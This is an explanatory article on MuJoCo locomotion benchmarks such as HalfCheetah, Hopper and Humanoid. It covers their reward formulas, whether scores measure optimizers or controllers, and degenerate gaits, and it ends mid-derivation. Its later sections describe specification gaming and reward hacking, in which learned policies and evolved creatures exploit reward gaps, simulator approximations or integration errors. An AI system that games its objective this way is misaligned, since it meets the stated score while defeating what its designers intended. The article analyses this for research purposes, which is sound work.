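# Whether locomotion benchmarks test optimizers or test controllers

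## What a locomotion benchmark scores

A locomotion benchmark is a simulated task in which a learning algorithm must find a way to move a jointed body forward using motors at its joints. The body may be a single hopping leg, a flat two-legged "cheetah" or a humanoid. These are reinforcement learning tasks, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) described the locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo simulator as the most popular benchmarks for continuous control, in which each action is a set of real numbers (here, torques) rather than a choice from a short list.

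Researchers also read the scores as a record of progress. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) counted the simulated steps that published algorithms needed to reach 2,000 points on the HalfCheetah task, and found that this number halved roughly every nine months. The way the task awards points determines how well a cheetah with 2,000 points moves.

### States, actions and return

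Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step, the learner receives the state of the body as a list of numbers. In HalfCheetah there are 17: the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles, and nine velocities. The learner then outputs an action, which in HalfCheetah is six torques between −1 and 1, one for each motor. The simulator computes the body's next state, and the environment returns it with a reward, which is a single number. The loop repeats until the episode ends, either after 1,000 steps or, in some tasks, as soon as the body falls. The environment then resets the body to its starting pose, with a little random noise added, and a new episode begins.

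A policy, or controller, is the rule that turns the state into an action. It is usually a neural network, but Mania and colleagues reached high scores with policies that consist of a single matrix. For HalfCheetah, that matrix has six rows and 17 columns, so the whole controller is 102 numbers.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and a benchmark score is normally an average of returns over several episodes. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to maximize as

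η(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to T,

where π is the policy, r the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, T the length of the episode, and E an average over the randomness in the starting pose and the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues trained on the locomotion tasks with γ = 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. They reported performance without the discount, however, as is usual, and "return" without further qualification means that plain sum.

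The method of Mania and colleagues needs little more than the returns from its episodes, and no demonstration of running. It adds a small random change to the matrix and runs an episode, then subtracts the same change and runs another, and compares the two returns. After doing this for several random changes, it shifts the matrix towards the changes that scored better, in proportion to the difference in return, and repeats.

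### What the simulator computes

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that calculates how connected rigid bodies move under forces. Its equation of motion is

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf.

Here M is the inertia of the body, v̇ the acceleration of its joints, c the effect of gravity and of rotation, and τ the torque from the motors and other applied forces. The force from contacts and other constraints is f, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. Once f is known, the program calculates the acceleration with simple algebra and advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second. *Computation*, a chapter of the MuJoCo simulator's manual, explains that finding f is the hard part.

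Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic roughness that catches and deforms. Nobody can simulate these at the scale of a robot. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical models therefore reproduce only two effects: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. For perfectly rigid bodies, the first effect means that either there is a gap between foot and floor and the force is zero, or there is no gap and the floor may push back. Friction adds a similar condition, that a foot sticks while the sideways force is below a limit and slides only when the force reaches it.

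A simulator has to satisfy these conditions at every contact point at once, and the points affect each other through the body. The MuJoCo developers note that the standard formulation with friction is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. They replaced the strict either-or condition with a penalty for violating it. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the minimum by moving downhill. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), this guarantees a unique solution at each step, and the resulting speed made MuJoCo popular, especially with reinforcement learning researchers.

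The MuJoCo developers write that, for optimization, "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation". Training needs the speed because it takes so many steps. Some of the HalfCheetah results that Mania and colleagues compare come after 10 million steps of training. At 0.05 seconds a step, one such run contains almost six days of simulated movement.

The smoothing introduces errors at the feet. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes two of opposite sign: a contact under load sinks into the surface, and a sliding contact carries force across a small gap. The MuJoCo developers accept that their model departs from the rigid one but regard the effects as numerically small. They also dispute that the rigid model is the right standard, because all real materials give a little and engineers usually make the contact surfaces of robots soft on purpose. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact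 Simulation* (2024) is more critical. It argues that MuJoCo's robustness made it the standard testbed for reinforcement learning, but that its distance from reality still limits its use in robotics. Both views can be correct for the uses they address. A benchmark has only the smoothed floor, which is as much a part of the stated objective (the reward and environment as written in the code) as the reward is.

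### Three rewards, term by term

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid became standard through OpenAI's software library Gym. The non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains them in a successor library, Gymnasium. The current versions are labelled v5, and the coefficients below are their defaults.

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional body of nine parts, with motors at the thighs, shins and feet. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives its reward for each step as

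reward = Δx/Δt − 0.1 × ‖a‖².

The first term is forward speed, where Δx is the distance the tip of the body moves forward during the step and Δt is 0.05 seconds. The second is the control cost, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the six squared torques. There is no bonus for staying upright and an episode never ends early, so a cheetah that lands on its back still earns points for any forward movement.

Hopper is a torso on one leg with a foot, also two-dimensional, with three motors. From the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page:

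reward = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.001 × ‖a‖².

The 1 is the "healthy reward", a bonus for each step on which the hopper has not fallen. The episode ends when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or lower, or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. It also ends if any other state value leaves the range from −100 to 100.

Humanoid is three-dimensional, with arms, legs and 17 motors, each limited to torques between −0.4 and 0.4. Its reward, on the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, is

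reward = 5 + 1.25 × Δx/Δt − 0.1 × ‖a‖² − contact cost.

The contact cost penalizes large external forces on the body. It weights their squares by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the total is capped. The torso starts at a height of about 1.4, and the episode ends when that height leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Unlike Hopper, Humanoid does not end the episode based on torso angle.

Early termination acts as a penalty, although the formulas include no such penalty. A humanoid that falls at step 100 loses the bonus for the remaining 900 steps, which is 4,500 points, plus any reward it would have received for moving. The bonus also determines how much staying upright counts relative to speed. For the humanoid, the bonus for one more step upright equals the reward for one step at 4 metres per second. For the hopper, the equivalent speed is 1 metre per second.

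The designers had a reason to include the bonus. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a test of bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker in a different simulator, PyBullet. Every policy was scored afterwards without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With 0, the algorithm had trouble discovering a basic walk, and with 5, it learned to collect the bonus at the expense of the rest of the reward. Mania and colleagues had the second problem in Gym, where their method kept finding policies that stood still for the whole episode. They subtracted the bonus during training and put it back for the final scores. They guess that the bonus was meant for policies with random actions, which never keep the body completely still.

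Some tasks differ between versions despite sharing a name. Before v5, the code gave the Hopper and Humanoid bonus on every step, even when the body had already fallen. A bug in Humanoid-v4 set the contact cost to zero. The humanoid's body changed slightly in Gym 0.21, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after that change are not comparable.

### From return to speed

Because the formulas are short, anyone can convert a return back into a speed. The table gives the figures for a full episode of 1,000 steps.

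| Task | Simulated time | Points for standing still, before costs | Points for each 1 m/s of average speed | Largest possible control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50 s | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Hopper | 8 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 15 s | 5,000 | 1,250 | 272 |

Take a return of 10,000 on HalfCheetah. The speed terms add up to (x₁ − x₀)/0.05 + (x₂ − x₁)/0.05 + … , and every position between the first and the last cancels. What remains is the total distance divided by 0.05, or 20 points per metre:

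return = 20 × distance − total control cost.

The control cost is between 0 and 600 points, so a return of 10,000 points corresponds to 500 to 530 metres in 50 seconds, or an average of 10 to 10.6 metres per second. That is about the average speed of a world-class 100-metre sprint. Algorithms have exceeded it. Mania and colleagues, for example, list a return of about 11,500 points for an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic. By the same conversion, Dorner's 2,000 points correspond to an average of 2 to 2.6 metres per second.

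Because of the cancellation, two cheetahs that finish at the same spot with the same control cost get exactly the same return, however they moved along the way.

On Humanoid, Mania and colleagues measured how long their method took to reach a return of 6,000, a threshold also used in earlier work. A humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, or five sixths of the threshold, less a small cost for the torques that keep it up. The other 1,000 points require an average of 1 point per time step, which means moving forward at 0.8 metres per second, since the reward is 1.25 points per metre per second. If every motor ran at its limit throughout, the required speed would rise to about 1 metre per second, leaving the contact cost aside. Both speeds are a slow walk, covering 12 to 15 metres in total.

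Mania and colleagues mention lower thresholds of 5,280 and 2,500 from the literature, neither of which they considered meaningful for locomotion. A humanoid can reach 5,280 by moving at about 0.22 metres per second, and 2,500 just by standing for half the episode. Their own best policies averaged more than 11,500, which requires a speed of at least 5.2 metres per second.

The large fixed bonus also distorts comparisons. A return of 7,000 is a sixth higher than one of 6,000, but it reflects twice the speed, 1.6 metres per second instead of 0.8. On HalfCheetah, the score and the speed rise almost in proportion. Hopper lies in between. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper. Standing still provides 1,000 of that, and the rest requires an average speed of 2.8 metres per second.

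### The DeepMind Control Suite

Gym's main alternative, DeepMind's Control Suite, uses the same simulator and similar bodies but scores tasks differently. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2020) explains that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, with one exception outside locomotion. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns fall between 0 and 1,000. The designers wanted learning curves that people could read at a glance and average across tasks. They write that a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but that a score below 800 is certainly not the best possible.

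For their cheetah, the reward at forward speed v is

r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1)).

The Control Suite reward rises linearly with speed up to 10 metres per second and then stays flat. A cheetah that holds 15 metres per second gets 1,000 points, the same as one that holds 10, whereas under the Gym formula the faster one would be ahead by 5,000 points before control costs. Because the cap applies at every step, the intermediate positions no longer cancel out of the total. If a cheetah spends half its time at 5 metres per second and half at 15, Gym would reward its forward motion according to its average speed of 10, but the Control Suite gives it only 750 points.

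The humanoid's three tasks, stand, walk and run, differ in the desired horizontal speed, which is 0, 1 and 10 metres per second respectively. The hopper has a stand task, which rewards it for raising its torso to a minimum height, and a hop task, which rewards torso height and forward speed.

Control Suite tasks also have no terminal states. A hopper that falls over stays in the episode and can use the remaining steps to get up. The fall lowers its reward through the height term, whereas in Gym it would end the episode. The cheetah's reward has no height term, so its posture matters as little as it does in Gym. The cap removes the incentive to run faster than 10 metres per second but doesn't favour any particular way of moving.

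### What the task authors asked for

Duan and colleagues included HalfCheetah, Hopper and two humanoids in a benchmark of 31 tasks, released as part of a library named rllab. They wrote that the goal for all their locomotion tasks is "to move forward as quickly as possible". This goal doesn't specify a gait, and their rewards fit it fairly well. Each reward gives forward speed a weight of 1. The humanoid's bonus for staying up is 0.2 per step, compared with 5 in Gym, so an rllab humanoid that stood still for a full episode of 500 steps would collect about 100 points. The humanoid reward also includes a small penalty for sideways and vertical speed, which is at least a mild preference about how the body should move.

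The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation says the goal of HalfCheetah is to make the cheetah "run forward (right) as fast as possible", and credits the design to a paper by Paweł Wawrzyński about a cat-like robot learning to run. The hopper should "make hops that move in the forward (right) direction", and the humanoid should "walk forward as fast as possible without falling over". All three rewards include speed, and those for the hopper and humanoid also include a rough test for having fallen, but none has a term that distinguishes running, hopping or walking from any other way of covering the ground.

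Tassa and colleagues noted that many styles of movement can solve their humanoid task, including running backwards or sideways. They considered this useful because it lets researchers study how algorithms settle on one solution among several. A user who knows only the task's name, "run", would probably expect something narrower.

When a HalfCheetah earns a high return by cartwheeling, some researchers conclude that the learning algorithm did its job well, because it maximized the reward it was given. Others conclude that the benchmark fails to measure control. They may call the cartwheel specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its author wanted.

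## Optimizer and controller: two things one score can be taken to measure

Of the two conclusions about the cartwheeling cheetah, one is about the learning algorithm that found the cartwheel and the other is about the cartwheel itself. Every benchmark run involves both an algorithm and a policy but yields a single number.

### The two readings

Let A be a learning algorithm, M an environment (the body, the simulator and the reward together) and B a budget, usually a number of simulated time steps. Running the algorithm produces a policy, π = A(M, B). Its score is the expected return in the same environment, J_M(π). Training involves random choices, so two runs of one algorithm end in different policies, and researchers normally average over several:

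score of A = average over runs of J_M(A(M, B)).

On the optimizer reading, a high score means that A finds policies with a high return in M within the budget B. This reading adds little to the measurement beyond a standard for "high", such as the returns that other algorithms reach with the same budget. If someone tried fifty settings of the algorithm and kept the best, A includes that search and B should cover all fifty runs, whether a person, a script or a language model chose the settings.

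On the controller reading, a high score means that π can move the body competently. A competent running controller should keep the body running when the floor is a little more slippery than in training, when something knocks the torso, or when one leg is heavier than in the simulator. If it is meant for a robot, it should also work on the robot. A claim of competence therefore covers a range of environments M′, but the benchmark contains only M, the environment in which the algorithm trained.

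A researcher would test the optimizer in M′ by running A again there and measuring the return of the new policy. She would test the controller by moving the old policy to M′ unchanged and watching what the body does.

In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, the researcher Nathan Lambert points out that people use "reinforcement learning" for both the framework and the policy it produces. He prefers to think of it as an optimizer. A sentence such as "reinforcement learning can make a humanoid run" could refer to either the optimizer or the controller.

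### Why neither implies the other

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, trained two controllers for a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and its legs. Both were trained for a million steps in the same simulation, with a reward for the distance covered in five seconds. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, produced a neural network that moved the simulated robot at 0.81 metres per second. A search over simple oscillators, which swing the joints rhythmically, produced a gait that moved it at 0.55. The real robot moved at 0.04 metres per second with the neural network and 0.36 with the oscillators, which was the fastest walk recorded for that robot.

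SAC was the better optimizer of the simulated task, but its controller was nine times slower in the laboratory. The network sent the motors rapidly changing commands, and because the simulation left out motor dynamics, jerky commands weren't penalized there. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated physics during training. Their result therefore doesn't show how well SAC can do with those remedies, but it does show that a controller can earn a high return in M and still fail just outside it.

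A policy that scores well in simulation can also work as a controller on a real robot. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a robot based on Gymnasium's four-legged Ant and a simulation to match. They trained 2,304 policies in the simulation with SAC, picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each for ten minutes on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, including the one that was fastest in simulation.

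In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, on the Control Suite's hopper. Both had done well on Gym's hopper, but they earned no reward on this one.

| | The controller works beyond M | The controller does not |
|---|---|---|
| **High return in M** | The fastest simulated Ant policy, which also walked on the robot (Lupu and colleagues) | SAC on the spring-legged robot: 0.81 m/s simulated, 0.04 m/s real (Raffin and colleagues) |
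| **Lower return in M** | Oscillators on the same robot: 0.55 m/s simulated, 0.36 m/s real (Raffin and colleagues) | MBPO and ALM on the Control Suite hopper: no reward (Voelcker and colleagues) |

A return can be evidence about a controller even when it doesn't prove anything. The Ant experiment gives an idea of how good that evidence is under favourable conditions, since Lupu and colleagues had matched the simulated motors to the real ones. Success in simulation predicted that a policy would walk on the robot, but not which policy would walk best. The policy that ranked first in simulation came sixth on the robot. Lupu and colleagues point out that this matters to anyone using simulation to pick the best of many policies.

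Nobody can run this check directly on the standard benchmark bodies. A score on Gymnasium's Ant, for example, measures a controller for a machine that doesn't exist. The Ant is about 75 centimetres tall and weighs 0.9 kilograms, a combination that Lupu and colleagues consider very hard to build from ordinary materials. Their robot is a third of the size and heavier, and its policies command joint positions rather than torques, as in Gymnasium.

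### Benchmarks and test environments

Voelcker and colleagues distinguish two uses of a simulator that correspond to the two readings of a score. They define a benchmark as a software library or dataset with community guidelines for standardized use and metrics that can rank algorithms. It is meant to test whether a method for obtaining policies works well. They contrast a benchmark with a test environment for a particular application. An engineer who has to make one robot walk may use a simulator of that robot, check carefully where it differs from the real machine, tune a learning algorithm in it, and then load the resulting controller onto the hardware.

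After training, the engineer keeps the policy and has no further use for the algorithm, whereas the benchmark researcher writes a paper about the algorithm and may never load the policy again. Voelcker and colleagues give the example of Atari games, which a researcher may use without necessarily wanting a program that plays them well. The games stand in for other problems that are harder to specify.

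If HalfCheetah is a benchmark in this sense, the optimizer reading is the natural one, and an ugly gait is no more a problem than dull play in Pong. But because the score in M is only a proxy, Voelcker and colleagues require that an algorithm which does well in one environment also do well in others with similar objectives. They specify that the algorithm should be trained afresh in each environment, not that a policy should be carried across. So when someone uses the score to recommend the algorithm for other problems, the optimizer claim also extends beyond M. It then needs evidence from other environments, as the controller claim does, but from different experiments. In their own hopper results, the ranking of algorithms changed between Gym and the Control Suite, which suggests that this evidence can be lacking.

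### Selection and control

The distinction applies beyond robotics. Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process that they ought to judge differently.

A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final output counts. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter standard for keeping them. A control process gets only one path through the world, and each decision affects both the outcome and which options remain. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into steering as it flies and can't go back to try another route.

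Training on HalfCheetah is selection. The algorithm can run thousands of episodes, and if the cheetah lands on its head in one of them, the algorithm loses only the steps. Within a single episode, the trained policy does control, because it has 1,000 steps and can't retry any of them. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, draws a similar contrast between two research problems. Episodic reinforcement learning allows endless access to a simulator, while in adaptive control, where a system must learn during its only run, "you get one go".

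Demski also explains why selection is easier to score. The space of candidates and the objective are both explicit, so one can compare the output with a randomly drawn candidate. Raffin and colleagues do much the same when they rescale their benchmark results so that a random policy scores zero. A controller takes only one path, so someone must first decide which alternatives to compare it with. A benchmark with a fixed reward and a fixed environment has an explicit objective and space of candidates, which makes it suitable for ranking optimizers, but it does not define the situations a good controller should handle.

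The essay doesn't formally define the distinction, and Demski describes cases that are hard to classify. One of the more confusing is reinforcement learning. He notes that its founders thought of an agent that learns while it acts, so that each mistake is a real loss, but that researchers now mostly use it offline to produce an agent. This made it less surprising to him that general-purpose black-box search had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems.

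Towards the end he considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing the same thing. People who worry about generalization error, for example, look at a learning algorithm from outside and ask how its one final output does in the true environment, which applies the controller reading to the product of a search.

### Where the tasks came from

Recht writes that the MuJoCo locomotion tasks began as tests of a controller. Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov had developed a form of receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. At each moment the controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, observes what happened and plans again. Constant replanning lets it correct for errors in the model.

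Voelcker and colleagues trace the hopper to a 2011 paper by the same group. Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, simulated a one-legged robot with three segments and two joints, and gave the planner this cost to minimize at each step:

cost = 10(v − 1)² + 0.1(h − 1)² + 0.01‖u‖².

Here v is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass, h its height and u the motor commands. The robot should travel at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass about a metre up, and any speed above that adds to the cost. A hopper at 2.8 metres per second, the speed that corresponds to Gymnasium's reward threshold of 3,800, would have a speed cost of about 32 per step, compared with 10 for one standing still. A hopper that held exactly 1 metre per second would collect only about 2,000 points in Gymnasium.

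After building the controller, Erez and colleagues tested how it handled disturbances. When they threw the robot to the ground or started it upside down in mid-air, it got up and resumed hopping. It also still hopped when they lengthened its top segment from 50 to 80 centimetres while the planner kept using the old model.

The humanoid has a similar history. In *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* (2012), Tassa, Erez and Todorov controlled a figure 1.6 metres tall with 22 degrees of freedom. Three terms of their cost function kept its weight over its feet and its torso upright at the right height, and the fourth penalized horizontal speed. The cost was therefore lowest when the humanoid stood still, and the interesting part was how it recovered from a shove or got up from an arbitrary position on the floor. The planner looked half a second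 ahead, using longer time steps and softer contacts than the simulation that stood in for the robot, so its model was always somewhat wrong. The planner ran seven times slower than real time on an ordinary computer. The group had written MuJoCo because this kind of planning needs thousands of simulated steps for each step of control.

In these experiments, the controller ran the search while the body was moving, so a robot getting up from the floor was evidence about both the optimizer and the controller. The researchers varied the disturbances and the body to see where the method would fail.

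Learning researchers then used the same simulated bodies to test learning algorithms. By Recht's account, two of the earliest researchers to try out learned controllers in MuJoCo were Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun, and the tasks later became standard benchmarks. The search now took place before the test episode. Researchers replaced the target speed with a reward for going faster and dropped the shoves and altered limbs, leaving only a little noise in the starting pose. They now varied the learning algorithm from one experiment to the next.

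Recht's account fits some tasks better than others. The Farama Foundation does trace its Humanoid to the 2012 paper, but HalfCheetah descends from Wawrzyński's cat-like robot, so from the start that task was about learning.

### How far a controller gets without feedback

Competent control of a legged body would seem to need feedback, meaning that the controller measures what the body is doing and reacts. Raffin and colleagues tested how much of a benchmark score is available without it. Their controller is open-loop: it decides where each joint should go from the clock alone. The desired angle of joint i at time t is

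qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ sets the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, roughly for the leg's swing through the air and its push against the ground. All joints share these two rates. The whole gait for HalfCheetah comes to at most 19 numbers, and for Hopper at most seven.

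They found the numbers with CMA-ES, a search method that draws a batch of candidates at random (30 here), runs each one, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards those with the best returns. A million steps on HalfCheetah took two minutes on a CPU, while SAC took 80 minutes, or 30 with a graphics card.

The Gymnasium tasks expect torques, so a small standard routine converts each desired angle into a torque by comparing it with the joint's actual angle and speed. Raffin and colleagues count this routine as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with one. The controller therefore has some feedback from the joints, but it doesn't measure the height, tilt or speed of the torso, so it can't detect that the body is falling over.

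These are mean returns over ten runs. Each algorithm had a million steps, except in the last column, where the oscillators had three million. DDPG is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that many later ones build on.

| Task | SAC | DDPG | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3 × budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
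| Swimmer | 240 | 25 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The clearest result is on Swimmer, a chain of segments that wriggles through a fluid and cannot fall. The oscillators beat SAC there, even though Raffin and colleagues had tuned SAC's discount factor for that task. A controller can get a top score on Swimmer without any information about how the body as a whole is moving.

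On HalfCheetah the oscillators reach 2,400 points, or 2.4 to 3 metres per second. This is far below SAC's score but above the 2,000-point threshold that Dorner used to measure progress. An algorithm can therefore pass that threshold with a controller that can't detect whether the cheetah is upside down.

The Hopper score of 1,241 is weaker evidence than it looks. Standing still earns 1,000 points, so the score could come from a slow shuffle or a few quick hops before a fall. Ant also gives a bonus for staying upright. On both tasks, the oscillators do not reach SAC's scores even with the larger budget.

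The gap between SAC and the oscillators may partly measure the value of feedback, but the oscillators are also restricted to a very simple rhythm, and a richer open-loop controller might close some of the gap. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* describes algorithms that learn an arbitrary fixed sequence of actions, and reports good results on a pendulum and two MuJoCo tasks. Given the same state and the same torques, the simulator computes the same next state. If every episode began in exactly the same pose, one could therefore record the torques from SAC's best run, replay them without sensors, and get the same return. Noise in the starting pose prevents this, and the benchmark requires feedback only to the extent that the body's dynamics amplify that noise.

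Raffin and colleagues also tested the trained controllers outside M. They corrupted only the first sensor value in the list, by adding noise or by fixing it at zero or at a large constant. SAC's returns fell quickly, while the oscillators, which never read that value, performed as before. When they retrained SAC with noise on the sensor, it learned to do without the reading, which suggests that a good score had never depended on it. The original policy relied on an input it didn't need, and its score didn't show this.

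Raffin and colleagues then pushed the bodies in random directions about 50 times an episode, which did hurt the oscillators' performance. They acknowledge that an open-loop controller can't recover from a fall and that locomotion outside the benchmark needs feedback. Erez, Tassa and Todorov had also used pushes to test their hopper and humanoid, but the standard tasks have none. A benchmark that kept the pushes would be a better test of controllers.

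The low parameter count also calls for caution, because the researchers knew that walking is periodic and built this into the formula. CMA-ES therefore searched a small space already full of plausible gaits, while SAC had to discover periodic motion. This makes the comparison of optimizers uneven, but it doesn't affect what the scores show about controllers, since the oscillators achieved them regardless of how they were found.

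### Locomotion as a test function

Some researchers use the same tasks in a way that makes no claim about walking. Once the form of the policy is fixed, a locomotion task becomes a function that takes a list of numbers, the policy's parameters θ, and returns one number:

f(θ) = J_M(π_θ).

With the single-matrix policy described earlier, HalfCheetah is a function f of 102 variables. A black-box optimizer searches for a high value of f by trying inputs and observing outputs, without access to f's formula or slopes. Random search, evolution strategies and Bayesian optimization all work this way, and they need no information about the cheetah beyond those outputs.

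Recht describes direct policy search as converting reinforcement learning into derivative-free optimization. He recounts that Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI got good results on the MuJoCo tasks with random search over neural networks, before Recht and his co-authors did so with linear policies. Random search is much older than the benchmarks. By his account, four research communities invented it independently, and Leonard Rastrigin, probably the first to propose it, wanted to use it to balance an inverted pendulum.

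Measuring the optimizer is different from measuring the controller, because algorithms differ in ways that have no bearing on which gait is best. Suppose someone subtracts a million from the reward at every step of HalfCheetah. Episodes always last 1,000 steps, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. But REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each random change by the raw return, and Recht calculates that an offset of this size would slow such a method by a factor of about a million. The random search of Mania and colleagues uses only the difference between two returns, so the offset cancels. In practice, users of policy gradients avoid most of the slowdown by subtracting an average return first.

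Reliability is another property of the optimizer that can't be judged from a single policy. Recht and his co-authors ran their random search 100 times on the humanoid, with settings they believed to be good, and it was slow to learn in almost a quarter of the runs. Someone who needs only one humanoid controller can keep the best run and ignore the rest, but a comparison of search methods has to include every run.

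## Degenerate gaits and what they exploit

The gaits of a humanoid that runs backwards and a cheetah that gets its speed from an arithmetic error can both count as degenerate, because both earn a high return without being the movement the task's name suggests. Running backwards needs only ordinary mechanics, but the cheetah's gait depends on an error that exists only inside the computer. Telling such cases apart requires asking which version of the task each movement satisfies.

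### Three layers of a task

A locomotion task has three layers. The first is the intended outcome, such as a cheetah that runs. The second is the task as described on paper, which specifies a reward formula and a body of rigid parts with weight and friction that obeys Newton's laws. The third is the code that implements it, which advances time in small steps, lets feet sink slightly into the floor, and stores numbers with limited precision.

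Only the code computes the reward, so every high-scoring gait satisfies the code. The gait can still depart from the written description of the task if the program computes physics or a reward that differs from what is on paper. It can also fit the description but miss the intention behind it, because the formula leaves something out. There are therefore four kinds of high-scoring gait: those that match both the description and the intention, only the description, only the intention, or neither.

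| Kind of gait | Where the return comes from | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Odd but physically sound | Ordinary mechanics in an unusual style | The return survives more accurate physics, and an ordinary gait earns at least as much |
| Permitted but unforeseen | A gap between the intention and the reward | The return survives more accurate physics and beats an ordinary gait, but drops once the reward includes the missing condition |
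| Dependent on an approximation | A simplification in the simulator | The return falls with a smaller time step or in another simulator |
| Dependent on an error | Faulty code, or numbers out of range | The simulator logs warnings, or the return disappears when someone fixes the bug |

Degenerate gaits are exploit gaits unless they are odd but physically sound. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction in its collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. It files cases where the score fails to capture the experimenter's goal under "misspecified fitness functions", and cases that depend on software or hardware faults under "unintended debugging".

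### The cheetah on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses at how the algorithm, Normalized Advantage Function, produced this gait. During early random actions, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. It then found that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned a bit more. Once the cheetah landed on its back in every episode, learning to move from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

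Each of these steps increases the return because HalfCheetah rewards distance in any posture. Irpan calls the result a poor local optimum, where small changes to the policy lower the return and the search gets stuck even though a much better policy exists. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the one the designer intended. In his experience, poor local optima are far more common.

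Scoring an ordinary run under the same reward is a way to check his classification. If the run earns more, the cheetah's gait on its back exploits nothing, and a better optimizer should eventually move away from it. If the gait's return is also low, it is just a bad solution.

Other odd gaits, such as the backwards and sideways runs that the Control Suite's designers accepted, may be as good as the ordinary ones. The same may be true of some of the unusual humanoid gaits that Mania and colleagues found with random search.

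### Falling as a way to travel

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for useful limbs or snake-like motion, but as Lehman and colleagues recount, the early creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

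When a uniform tower of height h topples about its base, its centre moves sideways by h/2, an average speed of h/20 over ten seconds. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score, and the creature needs no controller. The fall breaks no law of physics. Sims wanted creatures that propelled themselves, but his formula also rewarded creatures that started with a lot of potential energy. He fixed this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

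Changing the reward in this way also works as a test, but it can introduce a new gap. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched those creatures, he saw a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

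A HalfCheetah can't grow taller, and a single fall earns little reward in a 50-second episode. To earn a high return by falling, it would have to fall forward repeatedly, which is roughly what cartwheeling is.

### Energy from the time step

Sims also tried to evolve swimmers, and there the fault lay in the physics. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which calculates the next position and velocity as if nothing changed during the time step. The effect is easy to see for a limb that swings on a spring. If x is its position, v its velocity, h the time step and ω the rate at which it swings, the method computes

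x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x.

The limb's energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and substituting the new values gives

E_new = (1 + h²ω²)·E.

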